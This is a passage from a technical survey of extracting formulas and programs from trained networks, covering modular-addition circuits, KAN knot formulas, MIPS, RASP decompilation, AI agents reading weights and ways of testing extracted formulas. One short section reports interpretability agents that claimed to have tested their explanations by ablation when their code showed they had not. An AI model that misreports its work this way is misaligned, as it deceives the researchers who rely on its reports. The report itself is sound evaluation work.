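Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, approached the problem from the other side and constructed weights that solve it. The derivation is short because the neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU. Each neuron has a separate table for each input, cos(ka + φ₁) and cos(kb + φ₂), and its output weights are cos(kc + φ₃). Squaring the sum of the two cosines produces twice their product, which is

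2·cos(ka + φ₁)·cos(kb + φ₂) = cos(k(a+b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(k(a−b) + φ₁ − φ₂).

If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, multiplying the first term on the right by the output weight gives ½cos(k(a+b−c)), in which the phases have cancelled, plus a wave that still contains them. All the remaining terms contain phases too. If the phases are random, the terms containing them average out across neurons, leaving the clock formula. This network has no attention layer, so an output that matches the clock formula does not prove that attention did the multiplication.

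Gromov reported that in trained networks φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero, and that each neuron's weights concentrated on one frequency during training, though less completely than in the constructed solution. For ReLU neurons, Gromov gave no derivation, only a plot showing that the same weights also work with more neurons.

### Plotting the phases

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, considered this evidence too thin to show that trained networks follow the formula. They gave Gromov credit only for the single frequencies, although the clustering of the phases goes somewhat further. They wanted a derivation for ReLU, checked against a network that somebody had actually trained. Their main network had p = 59, constant attention and 512 neurons, and answered all 3,481 questions correctly. They worked in five steps:

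1. They simplified the network. With constant attention, and ignoring some connections that bypass the neurons and contribute little, the scores are approximately the sum over neurons given earlier.
2. They applied the Fourier transform to the input tables and the output weights, and found four key frequencies: 12, 18, 21 and 22.
3. They grouped the neurons by frequency. For most neurons, a single frequency explained over 96% of the variance in the sum that enters ReLU and over 98% of the variance in the output weights, and it was almost always the same frequency in both places.
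4. For each neuron in a group, they plotted the phase of the output weights, ψ, against the phase of the input table, φ. For frequency 12, the points lay on the line ψ = 2φ with an R² above 0.99.
5. They replaced each neuron by its main wave and set ψ equal to 2φ.

The fourth step depended on writing each wave as an amplitude and a phase. Nanda and colleagues had used separate sine and cosine coefficients, which make the same relation much harder to spot. In that form, a neuron with input coefficients cos φ and sin φ has output coefficients cos²φ − sin²φ and 2·sin φ·cos φ.

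After the fifth step, the contribution of one group of neurons to the score of c is

|cos(k(a−b)/2)|·Σᵢ wᵢ·ReLU(σ·cos(k(a+b)/2 + φᵢ))·cos(kc + 2φᵢ),

where wᵢ is the neuron's overall strength and σ is 1 or −1, the sign of cos(k(a−b)/2). The pizza factor is already there, since it is the same for every neuron in the group. What remains is to show that the sum is a multiple of cos(k(a+b−c)).

### From a sum to an integral

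Yip and colleagues treated the sum as an approximate area. Arrange the neurons in order of phase, from −π to π, and draw a rectangle for each one, as wide as wᵢ and as high as the rest of its term. If the rectangles cover the range without large gaps or overlaps, their total area is close to the area under a smooth curve. Replacing the sum by that area gives an integral with an exact value:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)]·cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(k(a+b−c)), with φ from −π to π.

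The reason is that clipping a wave creates new waves. As a Fourier series, the clipped cosine is

ReLU(cos θ) = 1/π + (1/2)cos θ + (2/(3π))cos 2θ − (2/(15π))cos 4θ + …

The original wave contained only cos θ, but the clipped one also contains cos 2θ. This is the doubled angle that the pizza algorithm needs, and the output weights pick it out. To see how, write θ = k(a+b)/2 + φ. Then kc + 2φ = 2θ − k(a+b−c), and so

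cos(kc + 2φ) = cos 2θ·cos(k(a+b−c)) + sin 2θ·sin(k(a+b−c)).

As φ runs through a full circle, so does θ. The part with sin 2θ integrates to zero, because ReLU(cos θ) is the same at θ and −θ while sin 2θ changes sign. In the other part, cos(k(a+b−c)) is a constant, and it multiplies

∫ cos θ·cos 2θ dθ from −π/2 to π/2 = [sin θ − (2/3)sin³θ] = 2/3,

where the limits shrink because ReLU returns zero on the other half of the circle. Equivalently, 2/3 is π times the coefficient 2/(3π) in the series.

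The sign σ makes no difference, because changing it is the same as shifting θ by half a turn, which leaves cos 2θ unchanged. The output weights must have phase 2φ, because with phase φ they would pick out the wave cos θ, and the network would use half the sum.

A network with eight equal neurons, at the phases 0, π/4, π/2 and so on, is a crude case of the method. With c = 0 and t = k(a+b)/2, four of the output weights are zero, and the other four neurons add up to |cos t| − |sin t|. Zhong and colleagues had noticed that this approximates cos 2t, and the error is never more than 0.17. Their example was numerical integration with eight rectangles.

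The paper's printed formulas contain some small errors. In the averaging step, the second a should be b. The last step of the algorithm uses cos(k(a+b)/2) and the matching sine, but the angle should be doubled. One version of the sum wrongly puts φᵢ inside the brackets that k multiplies, and defines σ as the sign of an absolute value, which is never negative. The paper also reverses Zhong and colleagues' attention scale, on which 0 means constant attention and 1 means ordinary attention.

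### How closely trained networks follow the derivation

In the main network, the sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. Yip and colleagues also proved a looser limit on this error without trying every input. The rectangles were irregular despite the small error. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases averaged 0.054, with a standard deviation of 0.049. Random phases would have a standard deviation about equal to the mean, so these phases cover the circle but are spaced hardly more regularly than chance. By a rough calculation, the same number of equally strong neurons at random phases would give an error of about 25%. The strengths of the neurons, or the way the uneven gaps are distributed, must therefore make up for much of the irregularity.

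They then trained 150 more networks with different random starting weights and different samples of the questions. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and its output, and in another 27, fewer than ten neurons had mismatched frequencies. Of the 100 networks with no mismatches, 78 had doubled phases with an R² above 0.9 at every key frequency. The sum stayed within 10% of the integral for 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks. Yip and colleagues conclude that most trained networks work this way, but only 78 of the 151, a slight majority, met both the frequency and phase criteria in full.

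### Why the output looks like a clock

The derivation leads to the pizza formula, yet the pizza formula was not the best description of the main network's scores. Fitted to the complete scores, it had an R² of 0.86, while the clock formula had 0.98. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy by splitting ReLU into two halves:

ReLU(x) = |x|/2 + x/2.

Keeping only the half with the absolute value reversed the order, with an R² of 0.99 for the pizza formula and 0.85 for the clock formula. So the derivation was right about that half, and the linear half, x/2, was adding something else.

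At a neuron's main frequency, the linear half contributes nothing, because the integral of cos θ·cos 2θ over the full circle is zero. But the neurons' input tables also contain smaller waves, and the largest of these nearly always has twice the main frequency. Neurons of frequency 12 have a secondary frequency of 24. Neurons of frequency 22 have 15, because a wave of frequency 44 is the same as one of frequency 59 − 44 = 15 when x takes only whole values. The phase of the secondary wave is about 2φ + π, and the added π flips its sign. For the two inputs together, the secondary waves add up to

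−cos(2ka + 2φ) − cos(2kb + 2φ) = −2·cos(k(a−b))·cos(k(a+b) + 2φ).

This wave already has the doubled angle and needs no clipping. The linear half passes it on, and the output weights turn it into a positive multiple of

−cos(k(a−b))·cos(k(a+b−c)).

In the earlier example, with frequency 12 and a − b = 32, cos(k(a−b)) is −0.999, so the secondary wave supports the right answer at almost full strength where the main wave fails. When a = b, the main wave is strongest and the secondary wave opposes it. If, for illustration, the secondary term has 0.3 times the weight of the main one, the factor in front of cos(k(a+b−c)) rises from 0.027 to 0.33 in the example and falls from 1 to 0.7 when a = b.

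The same conclusion follows from the Fourier series of the pizza factor,

|cos(k(a−b)/2)| = 2/π + (4/(3π))cos(k(a−b)) − …

The secondary wave subtracts a multiple of cos(k(a−b)), which is the largest part of the factor that varies. What is left is closer to a constant, and with a constant factor the pizza formula becomes the clock formula. A researcher who fitted both formulas to the network's scores would choose the clock and get the mechanism wrong. (The paper's own appendix on this point swaps the integrals of the two halves of ReLU. It also prints 2D² for a coefficient that should be 2D, and D is negative. It therefore describes a term as always helping the right answer when that term always hurts it, most of all where a and b are close together on the circle and the network has score to spare.)

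Zhong and colleagues had found the secondary waves in 2023 and called them accompanying pizzas, but judged them unimportant. Their network still answered 99.7% of questions correctly without them. This is compatible with the later finding, since accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest, and the secondary waves mostly change the size of its lead. The pizza formula had done so well in their comparison because stripping the network down to one circle had removed the circle with the doubled frequency.

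### Later work on the same formulas

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) supplies the argument for ReLU that Gromov lacked. It proves that if a network has ReLU neurons, independent random phases φ₁ and φ₂ for the two inputs, and the output phase φ₁ + φ₂, the probability that it answers correctly approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The average over neurons depends only on a + b − c, so the result is the clock formula without the pizza factor. The pizza factor therefore comes from using the same table for both inputs, which makes φ₁ and φ₂ equal and the output phase 2φ.

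A theorem by Morwani and colleagues, restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), gives a reason to expect such weights. Suppose a network of squaring neurons has at least 4(p−1) neurons, and its weights maximize the smallest lead of a right answer over a wrong one. Then every neuron has a single frequency, its output phase is the sum of its input phases, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

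He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, confirmed the pattern in a simpler network, with p = 23, 512 ReLU neurons and no attention. Every neuron had a single frequency and a doubled output phase, and the phases were spread evenly round the circle. They then replaced ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without any retraining:

| Function in place of ReLU | Correct answers |
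|---|---|
| \|x\|, x², x⁴, x⁸ or eˣ | 100% |
| x | 4.1% |
| x³ | 3.6% |

Guessing would be right 4.3% of the time. The series for the clipped cosine explains the pattern. Every function in the first row turns cos θ into something that contains cos 2θ. The function x leaves cos θ unchanged, and x³ produces only cos θ and cos 3θ, so neither provides the cos 2θ term that the output weights pick out. The derivation predicts which replacements will work and which will fail, and this is stronger evidence for it than a good fit.

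For squaring neurons, He and colleagues also derived a formula for the scores when all frequencies are present in equal strength. The score of c is proportional to

−1 + (p/2)·[c = a+b] + (p/4)·[c = 2a] + (p/4)·[c = 2b],

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds mod p and 0 if it does not. With p = 23, a = 3 and b = 7, the right answer 10 scores 10.5, the wrong answers 6 and 14 score 4.75 each, and all other answers score −1. The two false peaks come from the squared version of the pizza factor, because

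cos(k(a−b))·cos(k(a+b−c)) = ½cos(k(c−2a)) + ½cos(k(c−2b)).

The left side is the term that the secondary waves subtract in Yip and colleagues' networks, so those waves lower the scores of 2a and 2b.

Researchers disagree most sharply about what the formulas mean. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one method, the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem makes it possible to recover a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13, because only one such number has both remainders. A prime such as 59 has no factors to use in this way, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a set of neighbours on its own circle. On the circle for frequency 12, the neighbours of 48 are 43 and 53. On the other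 circles 48 has different neighbours, and only 48 is in every set.

Their account also covers how many frequencies a network needs, which the clock and pizza formulas don't specify. Assuming clock-shaped scores, they prove that a number proportional to the logarithm of p is enough. For p = 59, their theorem implies that four frequencies picked at random will give the right answer a lead of more than 0.4 at least half the time. This fits the three to five key frequencies that Yip and colleagues found in most of their networks. He and colleagues found all 11 possible frequencies for p = 23. That fits too, because McCracken and colleagues observed that a network uses every frequency if its inputs go straight into a single hidden layer, and only a few if it first learns its own representation of the inputs or has more layers.

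The two algorithms still have different formulas, even when they are described as one. At frequency 12 and a − b = 32, the clock formula gives the right answer a score of 1, while the pizza formula gives it 0.027. The shared description may be better for explaining why this kind of network can add at all. But predicting which questions will be hard for a particular network, or how removing a frequency will affect it, requires knowing which formula applies.

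The same ingredients appear in other settings. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports periodic weights of the predicted kind in a network trained to add four numbers mod 11. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds products such as cos ka·cos kb inside a model that receives images of two numbers and generates an image of their sum. Researchers have proposed conflicting explanations for networks trained on other finite groups, such as the permutations of five objects. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) try to reconcile these explanations in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*.

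## When to work by hand and when to automate

A formula search might have found cos(k(a+b−c)) in the modular addition networks if given the frequency and the cosine, but it could not have explained how the neurons produce that cosine. People work by hand when they need this kind of explanation. They also step in when a search fails for more ordinary reasons, which they can often find and fix.

### Why searches fail

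With too many inputs, the search returns formulas that use only a few of them and fit badly, and running it for longer barely helps. The remedy is to find out which inputs matter and drop the rest. In *KAN*, reducing the number of inputs from 17 to 3 lowered a knot-classifying network's accuracy only from 81.6% to 78.2%. Cutting inputs sometimes does more harm, as Tan and colleagues found with language-model layers.

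Wrong variables are harder to notice because the search still finds formulas that fit. But these formulas are long, and they get longer as the fit improves, as with the Lorenz system in mixed coordinates. Somebody has to propose better variables, such as distances instead of positions, and rerun the search.

A missing operator also leads to long formulas, but these tend to fit only within the range of the data. Plotting the output against one input at a time, with the others fixed, can reveal a shape the library lacks, such as a wave or a jump.

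Discrete inputs make a search harder because it works by improving formulas that are almost right. In addition mod 59, 29 + 29 gives 58 and 29 + 30 gives 0, so a slightly wrong formula can have an enormous error, and the error may hardly fall until the formula is exactly right. If there are few enough inputs, it is better to tabulate the answers for all of them and use a method made for such tables, such as a Fourier transform or a search limited to whole-number formulas.

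If a function is spread over many neurons, a search can fit every neuron and still not reveal the function they compute together. Nanda and colleagues fitted quadratic formulas to 433 neurons, but the doubled phases became visible only when Yip and colleagues plotted all the neurons of a group together. A search also cannot write the sum of the neurons' terms compactly, whereas a person can recognise that it approximates an integral. Each term takes about a dozen symbols, so the sum for a group of 128 neurons takes about 1,500. Tan and colleagues capped their force laws at 25 symbols.

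Finally, there may be no short formula for what the network computes, or not the one people expect. The error then falls slowly as formulas get longer, and each new sample of data gives a different formula, as happened with the transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits. Working by hand can help show that the formula isn't there. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, a post by entrants in a contest, describes a transformer trained on labels from a hidden function. The entrants worked out how the network assigned its labels and argued that recovering the original function was hopeless because the network had never learned it.

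### The knot signature

Mathematicians and KANs have both produced formulas for the same problem in knot theory. A knot is a closed loop in space, and mathematicians tell knots apart by quantities that stay the same when the loop is bent or stretched. One such quantity, the signature σ, is an even integer that comes from algebra, and others come from the geometry of the space around the knot.

In 2021, Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to predict the signature σ from the geometric quantities. As *KAN* recounts, they measured how strongly the prediction depended on each input, and three stood out: a length λ and the real and imaginary parts, μ_r and μ_i, of a complex number μ. The mathematicians on the project then noticed that the signature follows the real part of λ/μ, which they called the slope, and proved a bound on the difference between 2σ and the slope.

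The developers of KANs later trained small KANs on the same three inputs. The table shows how often each formula gave the right signature for knots in the test data.

| | Origin | Formula | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mathematicians | λμ_r/(μ_r² + μ_i²), the slope | 83.1% |
| B | [3,1] KAN | −0.02·sin(4.98μ_i + 0.85) + 0.08·\|4.02μ_r + 6.28\| − 0.52 − 0.04·exp(−0.88(1 − 0.45λ)²) | 62.6% |
| C | [3,1,1] KAN | 0.17·tan(…), with a bell curve for each variable inside the brackets | 71.9% |
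| D | [3,2,1] KAN | about 25 constants, with sine, tangent, arctangent and nested exponentials | 84.0% |
| E | [3,2,1] KAN, fitted to a ratio | 4.76λμ_r/(3.09μ_i + 6.05μ_r² + 3.54μ_i²) | 82.8% |
| F | Two [3,1] KANs, one divided by the other | (2.94 − 2.92(1 − 0.10μ_r)²)/(0.32(0.18 − μ_r)² + 5.36(1 − 0.04λ)² + 0.50) | 77.8% |

Only B, C and D came from automatic conversion. D is slightly more accurate than the slope, but readers would learn little from it. E looks like the slope because the developers assumed the answer was a ratio of polynomials and fitted such a ratio to the trained KAN. For F, they trained one KAN for the numerator and another for the denominator. Multiplied out, F's numerator is 0.02 + 0.58μ_r − 0.03μ_r², which is nearly a multiple of μ_r when μ_r is small, as in the slope.

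The developers also picked the three inputs by looking at a plot of a larger KAN, chose the network shapes, and adopted the earlier decision to predict the signature. They already knew the answer, which is itself a ratio, and they report how closely each formula correlates with it. Someone without that knowledge might have had no reason to prefer E to D.

Formula A has no fitted constants and has a geometric meaning, which gave the mathematicians something to prove a theorem about. But it does not describe DeepMind's network, which was right for 78.0% of knots. If both accuracy figures refer to the same test data, the network and the slope disagree on at least 5% of those knots.

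*KAN* also compares automatic and manual conversion on a physics problem, finding the boundary between energies at which electrons move freely through a material and energies at which they are trapped. In one model the true boundary is E + exp(p) = λ·cosh p, where E is the energy and λ and p describe the material. Automatic conversion gave a complicated formula of sines, arctangents and exponentials that classified 97.1% of cases correctly. Replacing the curves by hand with straight lines and parabolas gave a shorter formula that classified 95.4% correctly. Even supplying cosh for p did not produce the true formula, because the KAN had to build the product λ·cosh p out of squares.

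### Turning recurrent networks into programs

A middle route is to automate the steps that a person would take. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, did this with a method called MIPS, which turns recurrent networks into Python programs. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a set of numbers that serves as its memory:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), yᵢ = g(hᵢ),

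where xᵢ is the current item, hᵢ the new hidden state and yᵢ the output. MIPS works in four steps:

1. It searches for the smallest network that answers every test example correctly.
2. It simplifies the weights. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so MIPS rewrites the hidden state in coordinates that turn many weights into zeros or whole numbers.
3. It replaces the hidden states with whole numbers or bits. If a neuron only ever takes values such as 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, these equal 1.5k + 0.2 for k = 1, 2, 4 and 5, so k can stand for the state.
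4. The functions f and g are now tables of whole numbers or bits. MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce the tables and puts them into a program with a loop.

In the network trained to add two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS decoded as two bits, the output and the carry. The formulas it found set the new carry to 1 if the old carry and the two current digits include at least two 1s, which is how people add on paper.

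MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, where a solution had to be correct on every test example. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when shown examples and asked for a program. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Michaud and colleagues left out tasks that the networks could not learn, so MIPS's 30 failures all come from the extraction.

The automated search failed on some tasks for two main reasons. First, noise put a few wrong entries into the tables. In a task that asked for |current number| − |previous number|, a person could see the rule in the table despite the errors, but the search could not because it needed an exact match. Second, some networks compute with continuous quantities, so they have no finite set of states to label. Networks that tracked the most frequent number in a list worked this way.

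MIPS also needs much more computation as the memory grows, because it labels clusters with bits by trying every possible assignment. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer for extraction that can handle continuous quantities. Each attention head must copy a single number from the list, and each small MLP has only two inputs, so PySR can find its formula easily. The extracted programs perfectly solved 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also closely matched five continuous tasks that MIPS cannot handle, including a damped oscillator. Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks that their operators could not express, such as detecting palindromes, so the results do not show how the method performs when a needed operator is missing.

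*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts programs from transformers that were not designed for this purpose. The method first rewrites the whole network as a program, which can have millions of lines. It then deletes as much as it can while still matching the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs, and tries to replace the remaining operations with simple ones from a library. For a network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

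When nothing in the library could replace an operation, people examined it by hand. Huang and colleagues did this for one operation in a network that sorts numbers. They looked at its outputs for a dozen sample inputs and concluded that it picks the largest entry in a list of weights, and signals the end of the output when no entry stands out.

The method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks for which a network could handle longer inputs than it had trained on, and on none of the three for which no network could. Huang and colleagues take the three failures as a sign that those networks contain no short program, which is plausible, but the method can also fail for technical reasons. For example, it extracted programs from networks that check brackets nested up to two, four and twelve levels deep, but failed on the network for three levels because it could not replace one step of that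 network with a linear approximation.

### AI agents as extractors

AI agents can now do some of the inspection. In autumn 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could write the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave such a network to Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and asked each for an equivalent Python program. The agents had the game's code and could analyse the weights with Python, but they could not run the network.

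The two agents finished in about four and six minutes. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both agents also described the same plan, in which two neurons track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

The network was an easy case, however, because Astra had written it like a program. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, whereas ordinary training leaves nearly every weight nonzero. Some weights were also so large that neurons acted as on-off switches. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games of their own, Astra worked out where objects were on the board but mostly missed the rules, such as which action does what. It often named a familiar game instead.

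Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar habit in Opus 5.5. Ahmed gave it the weights of small image classifiers as text, with no tools. One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known image set with four vehicle classes and six animal classes. Opus correctly split the ten outputs into these two groups using the signs of the output weights. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs to move the vehicles out of their usual positions. Opus found the new grouping in the weights but named the classes from memory in their usual order, so every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. Most of these tests were single runs, and an agent with tools might do better.

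*Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a related problem in a language model trained to simulate tiny transformers by reading their weights. The model got stuck at 45% when it had to work out a whole MLP block in one pass, because it had learned a shortcut from the input and ignored the weights. According to Ahmed, the project reached up to 99% on small transformers after moving some of the computation to ordinary code.

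Agents' reports also need checking. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have tested their explanations by switching off parts of a network, but their code showed they had not. The talk concludes that the bottleneck is now reviewing such work rather than doing it.

### A network with 432 constants

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 constants each. These networks show how difficult it can be to explain one completely. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

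ARC judges an explanation by whether someone can use it to calculate the network's accuracy from the weights. The calculation should be at least as precise as testing random inputs with the same amount of computing. The explanation of the smallest of these networks, which has ten constants and takes a list of two numbers, easily meets this standard. ARC's analysis also produced weights for a perfect version, whose two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The score for position 0 is the first minus the second, which equals x₁ − x₀, and the score for position 1 is the negative of that. The network therefore picks position 0 exactly when x₀ is the smaller number.

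Where the two numbers should cancel, the trained network weights them differently by about one part in 2,048. ARC used this difference to calculate an error rate of 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

ARC considers a network with 32 parameters more or less understood, but not one with 432 parameters, which has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers. The researchers found formulas for five of those neurons. One neuron holds the largest number before the latest one, or zero if all the earlier numbers are negative. Others hold the largest number outside one particular position, minus the latest number. These formulas follow from the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b.

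ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in its own design, so that design does not explain how the trained network does the task.

A later contest starts with untrained networks instead. According to AIcrowd, its co-organiser, entrants receive a network's weights and must predict each neuron's average activation more accurately than sampling does. ARC started there because good methods for trained networks are hard to design "even for tiny models".

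### The weaknesses of hand work

The five neurons ARC explained were among those with the fewest strong connections. People generally explain such neurons first and can easily mistake this for explaining the whole network. Reporting the number of unexplained neurons and their share of the output guards against this mistake.

People also tend to find what they expect. Opus's class names are an extreme case, but a physicist who knows the law behind the data runs much the same risk. Ahmed's controls would work for human analysts too. Before the analysis starts, someone else can rename the inputs and outputs or mix in a network with scrambled weights. An analyst who finds the expected formula in the scrambled network is not reading it from the weights.

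Work done by hand is hard to repeat because another person may notice different things. In the knot problem, DeepMind's team found that the signature depended mostly on μ_i, while the KAN developers found that it depended mostly on μ_r. In the KAN developers' tests, μ_r alone gave 65.0% accuracy and μ_i alone gave 43.8%. An automated search can at least be rerun with the same settings. Agents make it easy to get a second analysis to compare with the first, which is why the agreement between the two Breakout programs is useful evidence.

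The final weakness of working by hand is that it is slow. Analyzing modular addition took four papers over two years, while an automated search on one of Tan and colleagues' force laws took ten minutes.

### Choosing a route

For most components it makes sense to start with a search and do by hand only what the search cannot:

1. Decide what the formula is for. If it only has to predict outputs, a search may be enough. If it has to explain the network's steps, plan for hand work from the start.
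2. If the inputs are discrete and few, write out the full table and try a Fourier transform or a whole-number search.
3. Otherwise, run an ordinary search several times on different samples. If the same short formula keeps coming back, go on to test it.
4. If every formula fits badly, reduce the inputs. If only long formulas fit, change the variables. If the fit breaks down outside the data, add operators. Then search again.
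5. If the neurons have simple formulas that do not explain the output, plot the weights of all the neurons together and look for a relation between them. An agent can propose one, but someone should check it against the weights.
6. Set a time limit. If the samples still disagree when it runs out, report that no short formula turned up, and consider a local formula or a new network designed for extraction. A formula from a new network does not explain the old one.

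## Testing the formula against the network's outputs

Whichever method produced the formula, the first thing to check is whether it gives the same outputs as the network. This is easier than checking a formula against nature, because the network's outputs can be computed for any input and contain no measurement noise. Any error is therefore a real difference between the formula and the network, and plotting the error against each input often shows where the formula goes wrong.

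### Measuring agreement

The basic test uses held-out inputs, which played no part in the search. For numerical outputs, the usual measure is R² computed against the network,

R² = 1 − (average of (F(x) − N(x))²) / (variance of N(x)),

where F is the formula and N is the network. An R² of 0.99 sounds nearly perfect, but it allows a typical difference of 10% of the outputs' standard deviation, because the square root of 0.01 is 0.1.

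For a network that chooses between options, the simplest measure is the share of inputs on which the formula and the network make the same choice. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) uses this measure to compare short symbolic rules with the networks that control simulated creatures. The share means little without a baseline. If a network chooses "move forward" on 90% of inputs, a rule that always moves forward agrees with it on 90% of inputs.

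Comparing the formula with the original data is a separate test that can give very different results. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted simple models to the outputs of trained networks. Some matched their network closely but predicted the data worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data. If the simple model is also linear, it cannot have a lower squared error than the direct fit on the data used for fitting, because least squares finds the linear model with the lowest error. The network's advantage over a linear model may come from the small part of its behaviour that the simple model missed.

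### Average and worst-case error

A low average error can hide large errors on a few inputs. The extra fraction in the formula for Llama's multiplication is large at only four of the 900 possible values of x₀, so a tester who tries 100 random values has a 64% chance of missing all four. In general, if n random tests find no failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in n inputs fail, or about one in a thousand after 3,000 tests.

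A directed search finds bad cases faster. The tester starts from several random inputs and moves each one in small steps, using the derivatives of the formula and the network to choose a direction that widens the gap between their outputs. The search can end at a local peak, so the largest gap it finds may be smaller than the true maximum.

With a single input variable, a tester can get a guarantee from a grid of evenly spaced points. Let h be the spacing, and let L be a number that the slope of the difference F − N never exceeds in either direction. Every input lies within h/2 of a grid point, and over that distance the difference can change by at most L·h/2. Therefore

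largest error anywhere ≤ largest error on the grid + L·h/2.

If a network computes sin x exactly and the extracted formula is x − x³/6, the slope of their difference is at most 0.0026 in absolute value between −0.5 and 0.5. On a grid of 11 points spaced 0.1 apart, the largest error is 0.00026, at the two ends. Every point in the interval is within 0.05 of a grid point, so its error can exceed the error at that grid point by at most 0.0026 × 0.05 = 0.00013. The error is therefore below 0.0004 throughout the interval.

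For a real network, L has to come from the weights, and the bound is usually much looser. Each layer has a norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its inputs. ReLU never stretches a change, so the slope of the whole network is at most the product of the layers' norms. If this product is 20 and the formula's slope is at most 1, L is 21. With the same 11 points, the second term is then 1.05, which makes the guarantee useless. Reducing it to 0.0001 takes about 105,000 points, which a computer can still check easily.

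With more input variables, the grid can need too many points to check. In d dimensions, the centre of a grid cell is h√d/2 from the nearest grid point, and the number of points grows exponentially with d. The searches for force laws used seven variables. If each ranges over an interval of length 1 and L is again 21, bringing the second term down to 0.01 takes about 10²⁴ points. At a billion checks per second, that is about 40 million years. Compact proofs try to replace most of the checking with an explanation of the network.

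The guarantee also fails if L is too small. Dhar and colleagues list the product of norms as a measure of smoothness and report a value of 12.5 for an ordinary network trained on California house prices. They report an average slope of 34.9 for the same network. The average slope cannot exceed an upper limit on the slope, so at least one of these figures cannot be used in a proof.

A solver can also test a formula by either finding an input on which two functions disagree or proving that none exists in a stated domain. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), researchers fitted a small ReLU network to one circuit of a language model, proposed a short program to do the same task, and checked whether the program and the small network were equivalent. In one failed case, the program chose a double quotation mark where the circuit and the small network both chose a single one. A successful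 proof covers only the small network, so the researchers separately measured how well that network agreed with the original circuit.

### Outside the fitted range

A guarantee for one interval does not apply outside it. For example, x − x³/6, the first two terms of the Taylor series for sin x, quickly diverges from sin x as x grows.

| x | x − x³/6 | sin x | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4792 | 0.4794 | 0.0003 |
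| 1 | 0.833 | 0.841 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 0.14 | 1.64 |

More testing between −0.5 and 0.5 would not reveal this, so the tester has to try a wider range or report the tested range along with the error.

The test inputs need to cover combinations of the variables as well as the range of each one. Wetzel's four-variable data set, for example, lacked the combinations that could distinguish x₁x₂ from x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Sampling each variable independently fills such gaps, although it may produce some inputs that the network never receives in use.

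Far from the training data, we may no longer want the formula to agree with the network. Suppose a ReLU network has learned x² between 0 and 1, and its last straight piece has a slope of 1.9. At x = 3 the network outputs about 1 + 1.9 × 2 = 4.8, while the formula x² gives 9. The formula captures the underlying law better than the network does, but it does not describe the network's output there.

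### Repeating the extraction

A formula from a single extraction may be partly due to chance. Repeating the search with a new random seed shows whether the result depends on the seed, and repeating it with a new sample of inputs shows whether the formula depends on a few unusual points. Retraining the network and extracting again shows whether the formula reflects the task or only one set of weights, and formulas extracted from KANs have varied widely across training runs. Formulas from different runs should be compared by their outputs on the same inputs, because one function can be written in many ways.

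The earlier results of Dhar and colleagues on smoother networks had only one score per setting and seemed to depend on luck in the search. Their larger 2026 study used 20 data sets, with 50 trials on each. Penalising the network's derivatives raised the formula's average R² on all 20, by a median of about 0.03 and by 0.21 to 0.24 on three of them. These gains are too consistent to be chance, but the comparison still favours the penalty. In each trial, the researchers tried eight penalty strengths and kept the one that did best on the training data, while they trained only one ordinary network. Training eight ordinary networks and keeping the best would have been a fairer control. The scores again appear to measure accuracy on the data, so they don't show how closely the formula matches the network's outputs.

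### A transformer trained on orbits

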